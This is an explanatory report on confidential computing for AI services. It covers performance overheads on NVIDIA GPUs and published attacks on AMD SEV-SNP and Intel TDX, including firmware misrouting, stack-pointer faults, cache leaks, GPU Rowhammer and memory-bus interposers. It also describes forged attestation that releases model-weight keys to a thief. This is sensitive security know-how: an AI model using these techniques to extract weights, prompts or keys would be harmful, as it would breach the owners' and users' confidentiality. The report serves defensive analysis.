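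These figures are still far better than earlier estimates. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had no driver that supported confidential training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption in software for *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average. For the largest model, GPT-2-XL, sending fewer and larger messages reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. The workloads differ from those on the B200, but building the encryption into the NVLink hardware has probably reduced the overhead considerably.

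Neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so the data must go through the CPU at both ends and use the slow encrypted path twice. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that H100s transferred 3 GB per second between machines in confidential mode, compared with 40 GB per second without it. The 10–13% figure therefore cannot be applied to training across many servers. Hardware with TDISP, the standard for giving devices direct access to private memory, should eventually remove the detour through the CPU.

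### Restarting a service

Every restart sends the model weights through the encrypted path again. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 59 gigabytes of weights, onto a B300. The standard loader took 287 seconds and an existing faster loader took 36 seconds. Their own loader, which copies through eight secure channels set up in advance, took 8.4 seconds. Times on the RTX PRO 6000 were almost the same.

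All these times are for confidential mode, so the improvement from 287 to 8.4 seconds shows the effect of a better loader. Copying the weights should take less than six seconds even at the reduced speed of 11 GB per second, so most of the 287 seconds must come from the way the standard loader works. Yin and Wang give no time for ordinary mode, so their results don't show how much time confidential mode adds.

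The difference matters when a server fails or needs a security update. If a replacement takes nearly five minutes to load the model, the operator must either accept a longer outage or pay for spare servers that are already running. The machine must also pass attestation before it receives the key to the weights. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attestation took about 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine, so there was no network delay. Neither figure includes the time needed to start the confidential virtual machine.

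Some services constantly load models because their models don't all fit in GPU memory at once. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this workload on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%.

### Other measurements

NVIDIA tested the B300 with patched software and measured performance losses of 1.0–7.5%, although the figure in the article's headline is 98% of normal performance. More independent measurements exist for the older Hopper generation, and they vary widely.

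Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found small performance losses on a rented H100, and the losses shrank as batch size and input length increased. Intel supported the work and supplied hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym, measured larger losses on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Schambach and colleagues, some of whom work for the confidential-computing company Scontain, report the largest losses of the three studies, on an H200.

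The studies also calculate their percentages differently. If throughput falls from 100 to 80, some report a loss of 20%, while others divide by the lower figure and report a gap of 25%. The table gives every loss as a share of ordinary throughput. For Schambach and colleagues this is an estimate, because they do not state their formula.

| Study | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
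| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17% for two models |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | About 39% for single requests, 26% for batches of 64 |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, switching between models | 31–41% |

Waiting times can jump suddenly in ways that an average loss does not show. With the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models, the confidential server reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, and the ordinary one at about 40. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. An operator who had tested only with light traffic would not have expected this difference. Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines, then testing with the service's real traffic.

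Small models can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel CPUs under TDX and lost about 5–10% of performance compared with an unprotected server. The loss rose to 12–24% when the work was spread over two processors, because data passing between them must be encrypted. For a model with seven billion parameters and few simultaneous requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. At a batch size of 128, the costs were about equal.

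## How have attackers broken the isolation with software alone?

AMD and Intel designed their confidential virtual machines to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. Since 2025, university researchers have published a series of attacks that succeed with this control and no change to the hardware. The researchers mostly used their own machines and told the chipmakers before publishing.

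Most of these attacks target AMD's SEV-SNP, but this does not mean Intel's TDX is safer. For *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) wanted to examine how both companies check a machine's configuration. They gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes documentation and some source code.

### Faults in the set-up

AMD's EPYC server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. The network routes each request to memory or to a device, such as a graphics card, following rules that are set each time the machine starts. AMD's Secure Processor sets the rules for memory. The host's start-up firmware (UEFI) sets the rules for devices, even though it comes from the motherboard's manufacturer and is untrusted under SEV-SNP.

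The Secure Processor then fills in the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its entries stop the hypervisor from writing to it. This protection does not work until those entries are in place.

Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that an attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the UEFI could misdirect the Secure Processor's writes during this set-up, an attack they called Fabricked. The Secure Processor reported success, but its entries never reached memory, so the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

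An attacker who controls the table can turn on debug mode, in which the Secure Processor decrypts a virtual machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. Customers check this mode only during attestation, so they do not notice a later change. The setting is in an encrypted page, but only the table protects that page from being overwritten. The attacker can overwrite it with random ciphertext, which decrypts to random data and has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The virtual machine cannot detect failed attempts. In 1,006 tests, the attack averaged 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

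The same page contains the virtual machine's launch measurement. The team replaced the measurement of an altered virtual machine with that of a harmless one, and the altered machine passed attestation every time. A key broker would give such a machine the key to the model weights, whatever software it was running. Debug mode also exposes the keys for the encrypted connection to the GPU, because the virtual machine keeps them in its memory.

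The team identified two root causes. The Secure Processor did not check whether the UEFI had locked the routing rules, but AMD can fix this in firmware. The network also applied the device rules before the memory rules when handling the Secure Processor's memory requests, although it handles requests from the main cores correctly. The researchers could not tell whether fixing this second flaw requires a new generation of processors.

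Many motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which could stop a criminal with a stolen administrator account from installing a modified UEFI. But SEV-SNP does not depend on this check, and cloud companies often have their own motherboards. The team used a board that accepts modified firmware. It did not try the attack on a rented cloud machine, partly because corrupted firmware could have made the machine unusable.

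Several other attacks exploit the way the Secure Processor prepares or manages protected memory:

- *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited the period in which the table cannot yet protect itself. It affected all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5).
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, showed that the hypervisor could change the addresses of the processor's internal devices and so trick the Secure Processor into writing values of the attacker's choice.
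- *Staleus* exploited a disagreement between the Secure Processor and the main cores' caches, which could hold different versions of the same data. It also led to debug mode and access to the virtual machine's memory.

*Mior* (2026) again exploited the routing rules. Discarding a write doesn't work if the Secure Processor reads the value back afterwards, so the ETH Zurich team redirected both reads and writes to a graphics card under its control, which could return the expected values. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor. It also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the Secure Processor itself decrypted the data.

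The team says Mior is unrelated to Fabricked or its fix. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machines to test them on. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, and a device such as a graphics card, which a GPU server already has.

These attacks all work because the Secure Processor, though itself trustworthy, reaches memory through connections that untrusted software helps to configure. AMD has to find and check every setting that could affect those connections, because an attacker needs only one that it missed.

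### A switch shared by two threads

Many processors use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one physical core run two programs at once. The operating system treats the core as two logical cores, but they share much of their circuitry. A hypervisor can run a confidential virtual machine on one and its own code on the other.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used this arrangement to alter the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine. A program keeps temporary values on the stack, including the address it returns to when a function finishes. The stack pointer marks the current position on the stack. To save time, processors track changes to this position with a small circuit called the stack engine.

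On AMD's Zen processors, an undocumented setting turns the stack engine on and off for both logical cores, but the processor does not synchronise the change properly. If the hypervisor changes the setting while the virtual machine is using its stack, the stack pointer moves by an amount the attacker can choose, up to 640 bytes at a time. The attacker can therefore make a program read the wrong value or return to the wrong place without decrypting the memory.

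The team, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tried four attacks:

| Target | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A program that signs data with a private key | One faulty signature revealed the key | Effectively all |
| Remote login with a password | The server accepted a wrong password | 7 of 10 |
| The command for gaining administrator rights | An ordinary user became administrator | 16 of 20 |
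| The operating system's kernel | The attacker chose which kernel code ran | 10 of 10 |

The failed login attempts did not crash anything, so an attacker could simply try again. Each took less than eight seconds.

The evidence is stronger for some processors than for others. The stack engine fault appeared on all eight chips the team lists, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but only two of them, a Zen 2 and a Zen 4 server chip, supported AMD's protected virtual machines. The kernel test ran on a laptop chip without that support. It is reasonable to expect the attack to work on Zen 5 servers, since the fault is the same, but the list does not include one.

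AMD rated the flaw's severity 3.2 out of 10, or "low", according to TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware*. The Hacker News (2026) gives 4.6, or "medium", on a newer version of the scale. Zhang and colleagues say the attack fully breaks the integrity of SEV-SNP.

The severity score and the researchers' assessment measure different things. Severity scores are lower for attacks that require administrator rights, because an administrator can usually do as much damage without the flaw. TechRadar also notes that this requirement greatly reduces the number of possible attackers. But customers pay for confidential computing because they do not want to trust the administrator, so the researchers' assessment is more useful to them than the score.

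AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls on the setting. The company fixed it with microcode, low-level instructions inside the processor that an operator can update. Customers could also ask for SMT to be turned off. A less restrictive AMD option leaves the second logical core idle while a confidential virtual machine is running, and the attestation report shows whether this option is on. But the standard Linux hypervisor did not support it at the time of the study.

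The team looked for the same problem on one Intel processor with TDX and did not find it.

### Data left in the cache

The Skyfall attack, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data directly from inside the processor. A processor's cache can keep a piece of recently used data in any of several places, called ways. To save time, AMD's processors guess which way holds the data from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterwards.

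Different addresses can have the same hash. For example, if the hash were the sum of an address's digits, 1234 and 4321 would both give 10. When a program reads the data at 1234, the processor could then fetch the data at 4321 instead. The processor discards the result once it detects the mistake, but by then the wrong data may have affected the timing of other instructions, and an attacker can use that timing to work out the data.

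AMD had already disclosed a group of flaws that cause this type of leak, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025 and introduced protections against them. *SKYFALL* found that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, so an attacker could reach data that the earlier attacks could not.

According to The Hacker News, a hypervisor can read part of a confidential virtual machine's saved state by deliberately making the virtual machine fail to start. The processor has already loaded that part into the cache when the start fails, and does not clear it as it usually would. Researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way.

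The disk-key test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the virtual machine one instruction at a time until the key appeared. Disk keys are important targets because some services keep model weights on an encrypted disk.

### Watching memory accesses

The host can also infer data from side channels without reading it directly. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents tools that let the host record the memory accesses of a virtual machine under Intel TDX. The tools can narrow the location of an access from a 4-kilobyte page to a 64-byte cache line.

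The researchers warn that language models are especially exposed when the serving software converts users' prompts into tokens on the CPU, before the GPU processes them. The software looks up pieces of text in a table, and the position of each entry it reads depends on the text.

An invented example shows how this could reveal a prompt. Suppose that each cache line holds the entries for two words:

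| Cache line | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | "fever", "garden" |
| 2 | "my", "blue" |
| 3 | "has", "lamp" |
| 4 | "daughter", "seven" |

The host sees the software use lines 2, 4, 3 and 1. Those lines allow 16 combinations of words, but only "my daughter has fever" makes sense. If the tokeniser (the program that does this conversion) is public, the host can work out the table from its own copy. A real system is noisier and has a much larger vocabulary, so how hard it is to recover a whole prompt depends on the software.

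Model weights are probably less exposed to this technique, because a program usually reads them in an order that does not depend on their values. But other side channels can reach them. Schlüter and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, which used the repeatable ciphertext of AMD's memory encryption to leak neural network weights and users' inputs. The wide variation in weight values therefore does not by itself protect weights from this kind of leak. Ciphertext hiding on newer AMD processors stops the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext.

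The host gets more precise measurements if it can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping. Intel added a protection against this to its TDX module. *TDXploit* then showed how to predict the protection's behaviour and single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than without the protection.

### Are side channels flaws?

In its security bulletin *TDXRay* (12 May 2026), AMD states that the techniques are already known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. AMD lists four families of its server processors there but says the paper reveals no new vulnerability in them. It advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

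Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) similarly says that the attack on Intel's own product relies on memory accesses that depend on secrets, and that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidance.

*SNPeek* (2025) presented a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP and used it on three privacy applications. AMD classes the paper's techniques as known too. AMD also treats side channels through its quality-of-service features, which divide shared resources such as the cache, as out of scope. When researchers extracted parts of an encryption key by measuring the processor's power use from software, AMD called it another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities.

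The companies' position matches what they promised, and a processor cannot easily hide all traces of a program's behaviour without giving up shared caches and other features that make it fast. The advice also works well for encryption software, which is small, changes slowly and is written by experts.

It works much less well for an AI service. To follow the advice fully, a company would have to check the tokeniser, the serving software and every library that handles a prompt, and repeat this after each update. *SNPeek* describes the available protections as either too specialised or too slow for practical use. Hornetz and colleagues say that developers also lack general tools for finding leaks. Customers who move existing software unchanged into a confidential virtual machine may get much weaker protection against a malicious host than they expect.

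Intel could also remove at least one of the leaks in hardware. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that the cache should record which encryption key each line belongs to. The cache could then hold both the host's copy of a line and the virtual machine's copy, so neither would push the other out and reveal which line the virtual machine had used.

AMD decides whether to issue a fix based on whether an attack watches a program or gets past an access control, a distinction that may not matter to a user whose prompt leaks. It accepted BreakFAST as within scope and assigned official vulnerability numbers to StackWarp and Skyfall.

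### Rowhammer on GPUs

The attackers described so far control the host, but an ordinary customer can carry out a Rowhammer attack on a GPU. If two customers share a GPU, one may be able to flip bits in the other's data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, which disturbs the electric charges that store the bits.

GPUHammer, published in 2025 by researchers at the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The team caused eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and showed that a single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

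One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. The number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. If the first of these changes from 0 to 1, the number becomes 32,768, which is 65,536 times as large. A weight of that size can overwhelm every other value in the calculation.

In 2026, three further attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program may use. An attacker could then read and change other programs' data, including model weights. GPUBreach also exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host. All three attacks worked on cards with GDDR6 memory.

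Error correction makes these attacks much harder. The usual form stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three or more flips in the same block can go unnoticed or cause a wrong repair. On the A6000, owners have to enable error correction themselves. The Toronto team found that it used about 6% of the memory and slowed AI models by up to 10%.

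AI data centres mainly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which normally run with error correction on. The Toronto team tried its technique on an A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, and saw no bit flips. This is encouraging but weak evidence that these GPUs resist the attack, because susceptibility varies between memory chips and an attack designed for HBM might succeed.

NVIDIA's confidential mode does not protect against bit flips, so the simplest defence against an attacker sharing the same GPU is to rent the whole GPU. A provider that divides GPUs among customers has to rely on error correction and on noticing the warnings it produces.

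### Which flaws can an update fix?

AMD has released or promised updates for most of the flaws in its processors. The remedies for side channels and Rowhammer are less complete:

| Attack | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Firmware, though one root cause may need new hardware | AMD lists updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Platform firmware | AMD announced it in May 2026 |
| StackWarp | Microcode | AMD released it before the attack became public |
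| Skyfall | Microcode and platform firmware | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior | SEV firmware and platform firmware | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| TDXRay | Changes to the customer's software, or a new cache design | Intel leaves it to the customer |
| GPU Rowhammer | Error correction; complete protection needs better memory chips | Available on many GPUs |

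The status of Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware, the status of BreakFAST from AMD (2026), and the dates for Skyfall and Mior from The Hacker News.

An update reaches a server only when the server's operator installs it. AMD gives platform firmware to the server's manufacturer, which adapts it for each model. The operator then has to restart the machine. The customer can't do any of this, but can refuse to release keys to a machine with old firmware.

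That refusal depends on the attestation report. Fabricked and Mior let attackers forge the measurement of the virtual machine's software, but a processor running outdated firmware still lacks the signing keys of newer versions, so requiring a minimum version remains a useful check. The exception is Milan, the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, from which researchers have extracted the secret used to derive all these keys.

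Customers also learn about flaws late. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. StackWarp stayed confidential for almost ten months. Such delays normally protect users by giving companies time to install updates. But Schlüter and colleagues point out that in confidential computing, the cloud provider, which may be the attacker, has to know about the flaw before its customers do.

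## What can an attacker with access to the machine do?

An attacker who can open a server can reach a confidential virtual machine's data once the data leave the processor for a memory module. Between 2024 and 2026, university researchers published five attacks on server memory, each using equipment costing about $1,000 or less.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker does | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
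| BadRAM | 2024 | Makes a memory module report a false size | Under $10 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Redirects memory addresses while the server runs | About $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Reads encrypted traffic on older memory | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Reads encrypted traffic on current memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Makes writes to memory disappear | $159 |

ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* gives the cost for BadRAM, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the costs for Battering RAM and WireTap. The costs for TEE.fail and DDRop come from the researchers themselves, and the DDRop figure excludes labour and development.

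These attacks require control of the host's software as well as access to the hardware. A dishonest cloud operator already has both, but a dishonest technician would need an accomplice or a stolen administrator account.

### Two addresses for the same data

Each memory module has a small chip with a kind of digital data sheet, as heise online's *BadRAM* explains. The server reads the data sheet at start-up to find out how much memory it has. In a BadRAM attack, the attacker changes the memory size given there.

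Suppose a memory module with 64 GB reports a capacity of 128 GB. The processor then uses addresses above 64 GB, which the module maps to memory that already has a lower address. For example, the addresses at 70 GB and 6 GB lead to the same place. AMD's reverse map table may stop the hypervisor from writing to a protected page at 6 GB, but it has a separate entry for 70 GB, so the hypervisor can write to the same page through that address.

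ITPro reports that the researchers used this trick to fake attestation reports and put back doors into virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. According to the news report *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices*, AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.4 out of 10 ("medium") and released firmware updates. AMD also recommended memory modules with a locked data sheet.

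AMD's updated firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets around this check with an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses only afterwards. The attack works on DDR4, an older type of server memory, and gave the researchers access to memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They could not test TDX because servers with TDX use the newer DDR5. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the attack leaves no trace.

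AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states that the attack is outside the published threat model and that the company plans no mitigations this time. Intel took the same view of its own processors.

### Reading a key from encrypted traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers to record encrypted memory traffic without changing anything in memory. Because the ciphertext is repeatable, the researchers can use it to build a dictionary of likely values. WireTap used this method on DDR4 servers to steal the key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports.

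The same group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then targeted DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier cost estimate of around $170,000 for such equipment. The group built its own with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. The analyser could record only one of the server's many memory channels, so the group altered the operating system to place the data it wanted on that channel.

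Their main target was a program from Intel that certifies a machine's attestation keys. When it signs something, it splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to choose a value from a table. Suppose that each piece is a number from 0 to 3, and that the attackers' dictionary contains these ciphertexts:

| Piece of the secret number | Ciphertext of the chosen value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
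| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 52 |

If the program then uses values with the ciphertexts 47, 19 and 52, the pieces must be 2, 0 and 3. Anyone who knows the whole secret number behind a signature can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to get the key from a machine with every security update and full trusted status.

They also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server that had ciphertext hiding, which keeps ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from an interposer. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's code was constant-time, as AMD recommends against side channels, but the server still wrote its data to memory as repeatable ciphertext.

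Intel (2025) responded that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, so an update could not have solved the problem on Intel's current processors.

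### Making a write disappear

DDR5's new command format makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to tamper with DDR5 memory. An interposer corrupts a write command, so the memory module rejects it, and then blocks the module's error signal. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded. When it later reads that address, it gets the old data, which still decrypt correctly because server memory encryption cannot check that data are current.

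Intel's TDX module depends on such writes to protect its secure page tables, which determine which memory each confidential virtual machine can reach. The module fills a new page of these tables with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the page keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the module treats it as a valid table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

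In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, as in the Fabricked attack. Once an attempt succeeded, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in plain text. The researchers then restored the original settings, so the victim had no sign of the attack.

Intel's integrity mode prevents this kind of tampering with another customer's data. But even in that mode, attackers can change the launch measurement of their own virtual machine. The researchers replaced the measurement of an altered virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and the TDX module signed a report containing the false value.

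The board runs at the memory's full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. Once it is installed, the attack needs only software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team is releasing the circuit designs and attack code, so others will not have to repeat the hardest work. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited. Both chipmakers again replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models.

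### Why one stolen key affects other machines

An attacker who reads a server's memory gets the data on that server, but one who steals its attestation key can remove the interposer and keep using the key on any computer, even against customers who never used the server.

On Intel's processors, a long-lived key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Intel issues a certificate for the long-lived key. Chuang and colleagues extracted this long-lived key. Anyone who has it can certify a new signing key and use that new key to sign a report with any contents.

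Consider again the company whose broker releases the key to its model weights only to attested machines. A thief has copied the encrypted weights from storage and now contacts the broker from an ordinary computer:

1. The broker sends a nonce.
2. The thief writes a CPU report that contains the nonce, the approved measurements and a hash of the thief's own public key, and signs it with a key certified by the stolen one.
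3. The broker follows the certificates to Intel's root certificate and finds that the signature is valid and the measurements match.
4. The broker encrypts the weights' key with the thief's public key and sends it.

The nonce and the hash of the public key stop replayed and forwarded reports, but they do not help here because the thief can write the correct values into a new report.

Each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing one key compromises only that processor's identity. But Keysight points out that a verifier cannot tell whether a report came from the processor or from someone who stole its key. A broker that accepts every genuine Intel processor with current firmware will therefore accept the thief. Intel can revoke the processor's certificate only after someone reports the theft, and an operator who stole the key from its own server has no reason to report it.

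AMD's processors are less exposed to this kind of attestation-key theft. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. In the TEE.fail study, the keys taken from the AMD server belonged to software inside the virtual machine. However, BadRAM showed that an attacker who can change a measurement may not need to steal the key that signs it.

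### How NVIDIA's attestation failed although the GPU held

Chuang and colleagues also used the stolen Intel key to pass NVIDIA's attestation, without finding a flaw in the GPU. They tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running applications in confidential virtual machines. They took an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

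The GPU's report was genuine, but the verifier relies on attested software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to that machine. An attacker who can forge the CPU report does not need to run that software, so the verifier cannot tell whether the GPU in the report is the one doing the work.

Asad and Grunseid describe a further safeguard, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes its checks. This protects data sent to the confidential GPU, but it does not help a user whose prompts go to an ordinary GPU instead.

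Schemes that build on attestation have the same weakness. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using TDX and an H100 to prove properties of large generative models. Its threat model excludes interposers on the memory connection and attackers who physically swap GPUs.

### Are physical attacks the chipmaker's problem?

Intel and AMD designed these protections for servers in guarded buildings, and they state in their technical documents that the operator is responsible for physical security. On this view, TEE.fail and DDRop show what happens when an operator fails to guard its machines, and a customer should choose a provider with good locks and careful staff.

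The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues see a gap between the chipmakers' threat model and applications that use TEEs explicitly to avoid that trust. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get the brief access that DDRop needs: a technician or contractor could install the interposer, someone could plant it during delivery, or a government could compel the provider to grant access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

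The chipmakers' technical documents have been consistent, but a customer told that data stay private "even from the cloud provider" would not expect the provider's technicians to be an exception. The companies do respond to some attacks that require physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack on the company's Secure Processor, and AMD released mitigations in December 2025 even though the attack is outside its threat model. It did the same for BadRAM. Firmware could help in both cases, whereas an interposer that reads repeatable ciphertext exploits the design of the encryption itself.

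How much the exclusion matters depends on whom the buyer fears:

| Buyer | Importance of the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A company on a large cloud that fears hackers and other customers | Low, because these attackers rarely reach the hardware |
| A developer whose model weights a state wants to steal | High, because a state can recruit a technician or tamper with deliveries |
| A customer that fears the cloud provider or the provider's government | High, because they can open the server legally |
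| A user of a network that accepts anybody's machines | Very high, because the machine's owner may be the attacker |

Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever the machine is, so an attacker can work on it at home for months. One such network, Secret, kept its contracts confidential with a single master key shared by all participating machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

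Users of AI services may be more exposed to an attacker with access to the machine than they realise. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI company that processes confidential data on a reputable cloud. The company knows where its service runs, but its users cannot check, because a valid attestation report would look the same if the server were in the company's own office.

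### Proving where a machine is

Attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding the location by using the cloud provider's TPM as a second root of trust. The provider issues a certificate that identifies the TPM as part of one of its machines.

The TPM and the TDX hardware both record how the confidential virtual machine starts. The verifier requests both records and checks that they match, which makes it much harder to combine a TDX report from an attacker's machine with a TPM report from the cloud. If the customer rents a bare-metal server, the TPM also covers the hypervisor. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with TDX. The method does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which has no registers for measurements taken after launch.

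With this method, the user has to trust the data centre again. Rezabek and colleagues describe it as a disinterested third party that would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This argument is reasonable for the user of an AI service that runs on another company's cloud, because the cloud company has little interest in the user's prompts. It is much weaker if the cloud company competes with the model's owner, if a government orders the attack, or if the attacker is a bribed technician, whose interests differ from the company's.

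Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses each processor's unique identification number, so it does not need a TPM. An organisation signs a certificate for every processor it manages, and the verifier compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai contrasts this with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report in Rezabek and colleagues' design, and adds that a TPM can have weaknesses of its own.

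Suppose a cloud company has signed a certificate for processor 17, and a thief has stolen processor 99's attestation key. The thief can forge a report, but the verifier will reject it because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to processor 99. If the thief steals processor 17's key instead, every report forged with it will match the cloud company's certificate, wherever the thief's computer is. TEE Anchor therefore assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines.

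The customer has to trust the organisation to guard its buildings, check its suppliers and keep the list up to date. If the organisation sells a server, for example, it must take that server off the list before the new owner can open it. But the organisation can revoke its own certificate as soon as it suspects a theft, without waiting for Intel or AMD. A model developer with its own data centre could sign the certificates itself, and would then have to trust only its own staff and suppliers.

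Intel and AMD have related systems. Intel's system lets a machine's owner sign for it in much the same way, but covers only Intel's processors. AMD can issue a signing key that ties reports to a particular cloud provider, though Sakurai doubts that other organisations can use this option.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared public register of processors and their locations so that customers do not have to rely on one company's word. Members may have to witness a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each new entry. Customers instead trust the majority of the members and the quality of their inspections. This takes more work than a company's own list, but suits networks whose participants do not trust each other.

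### Seals and sensors

A list of approved locations can exclude machines that are elsewhere, but it cannot stop a technician at an approved site from tampering with the hardware. Guarding against tampering requires physical protection around the server or the chip. A tamper-evident seal shows afterwards that somebody opened the case, while a tamper-responsive enclosure detects the opening and reacts, for example by erasing keys.

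AMD has begun to build some protection against tampering into its chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes three Versal devices with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the processor. If someone tampers with the layer or removes it, the chip will not start. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

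These devices are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and networking, not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines. The sensors guard against an attacker who shines a laser or infrared light through the back of the chip. They would probably not detect an interposer in a memory slot, because an attacker can install one without touching the processor.

To stop an interposer, an enclosure would have to cover the memory modules too. But technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, including memory. If every opening erased the keys, each repair would require another full check before the server could return to service. If technicians could turn off the sensors, an attacker could recruit a technician to do so. An enclosure also would not protect against an interposer that someone planted before the enclosure was closed.

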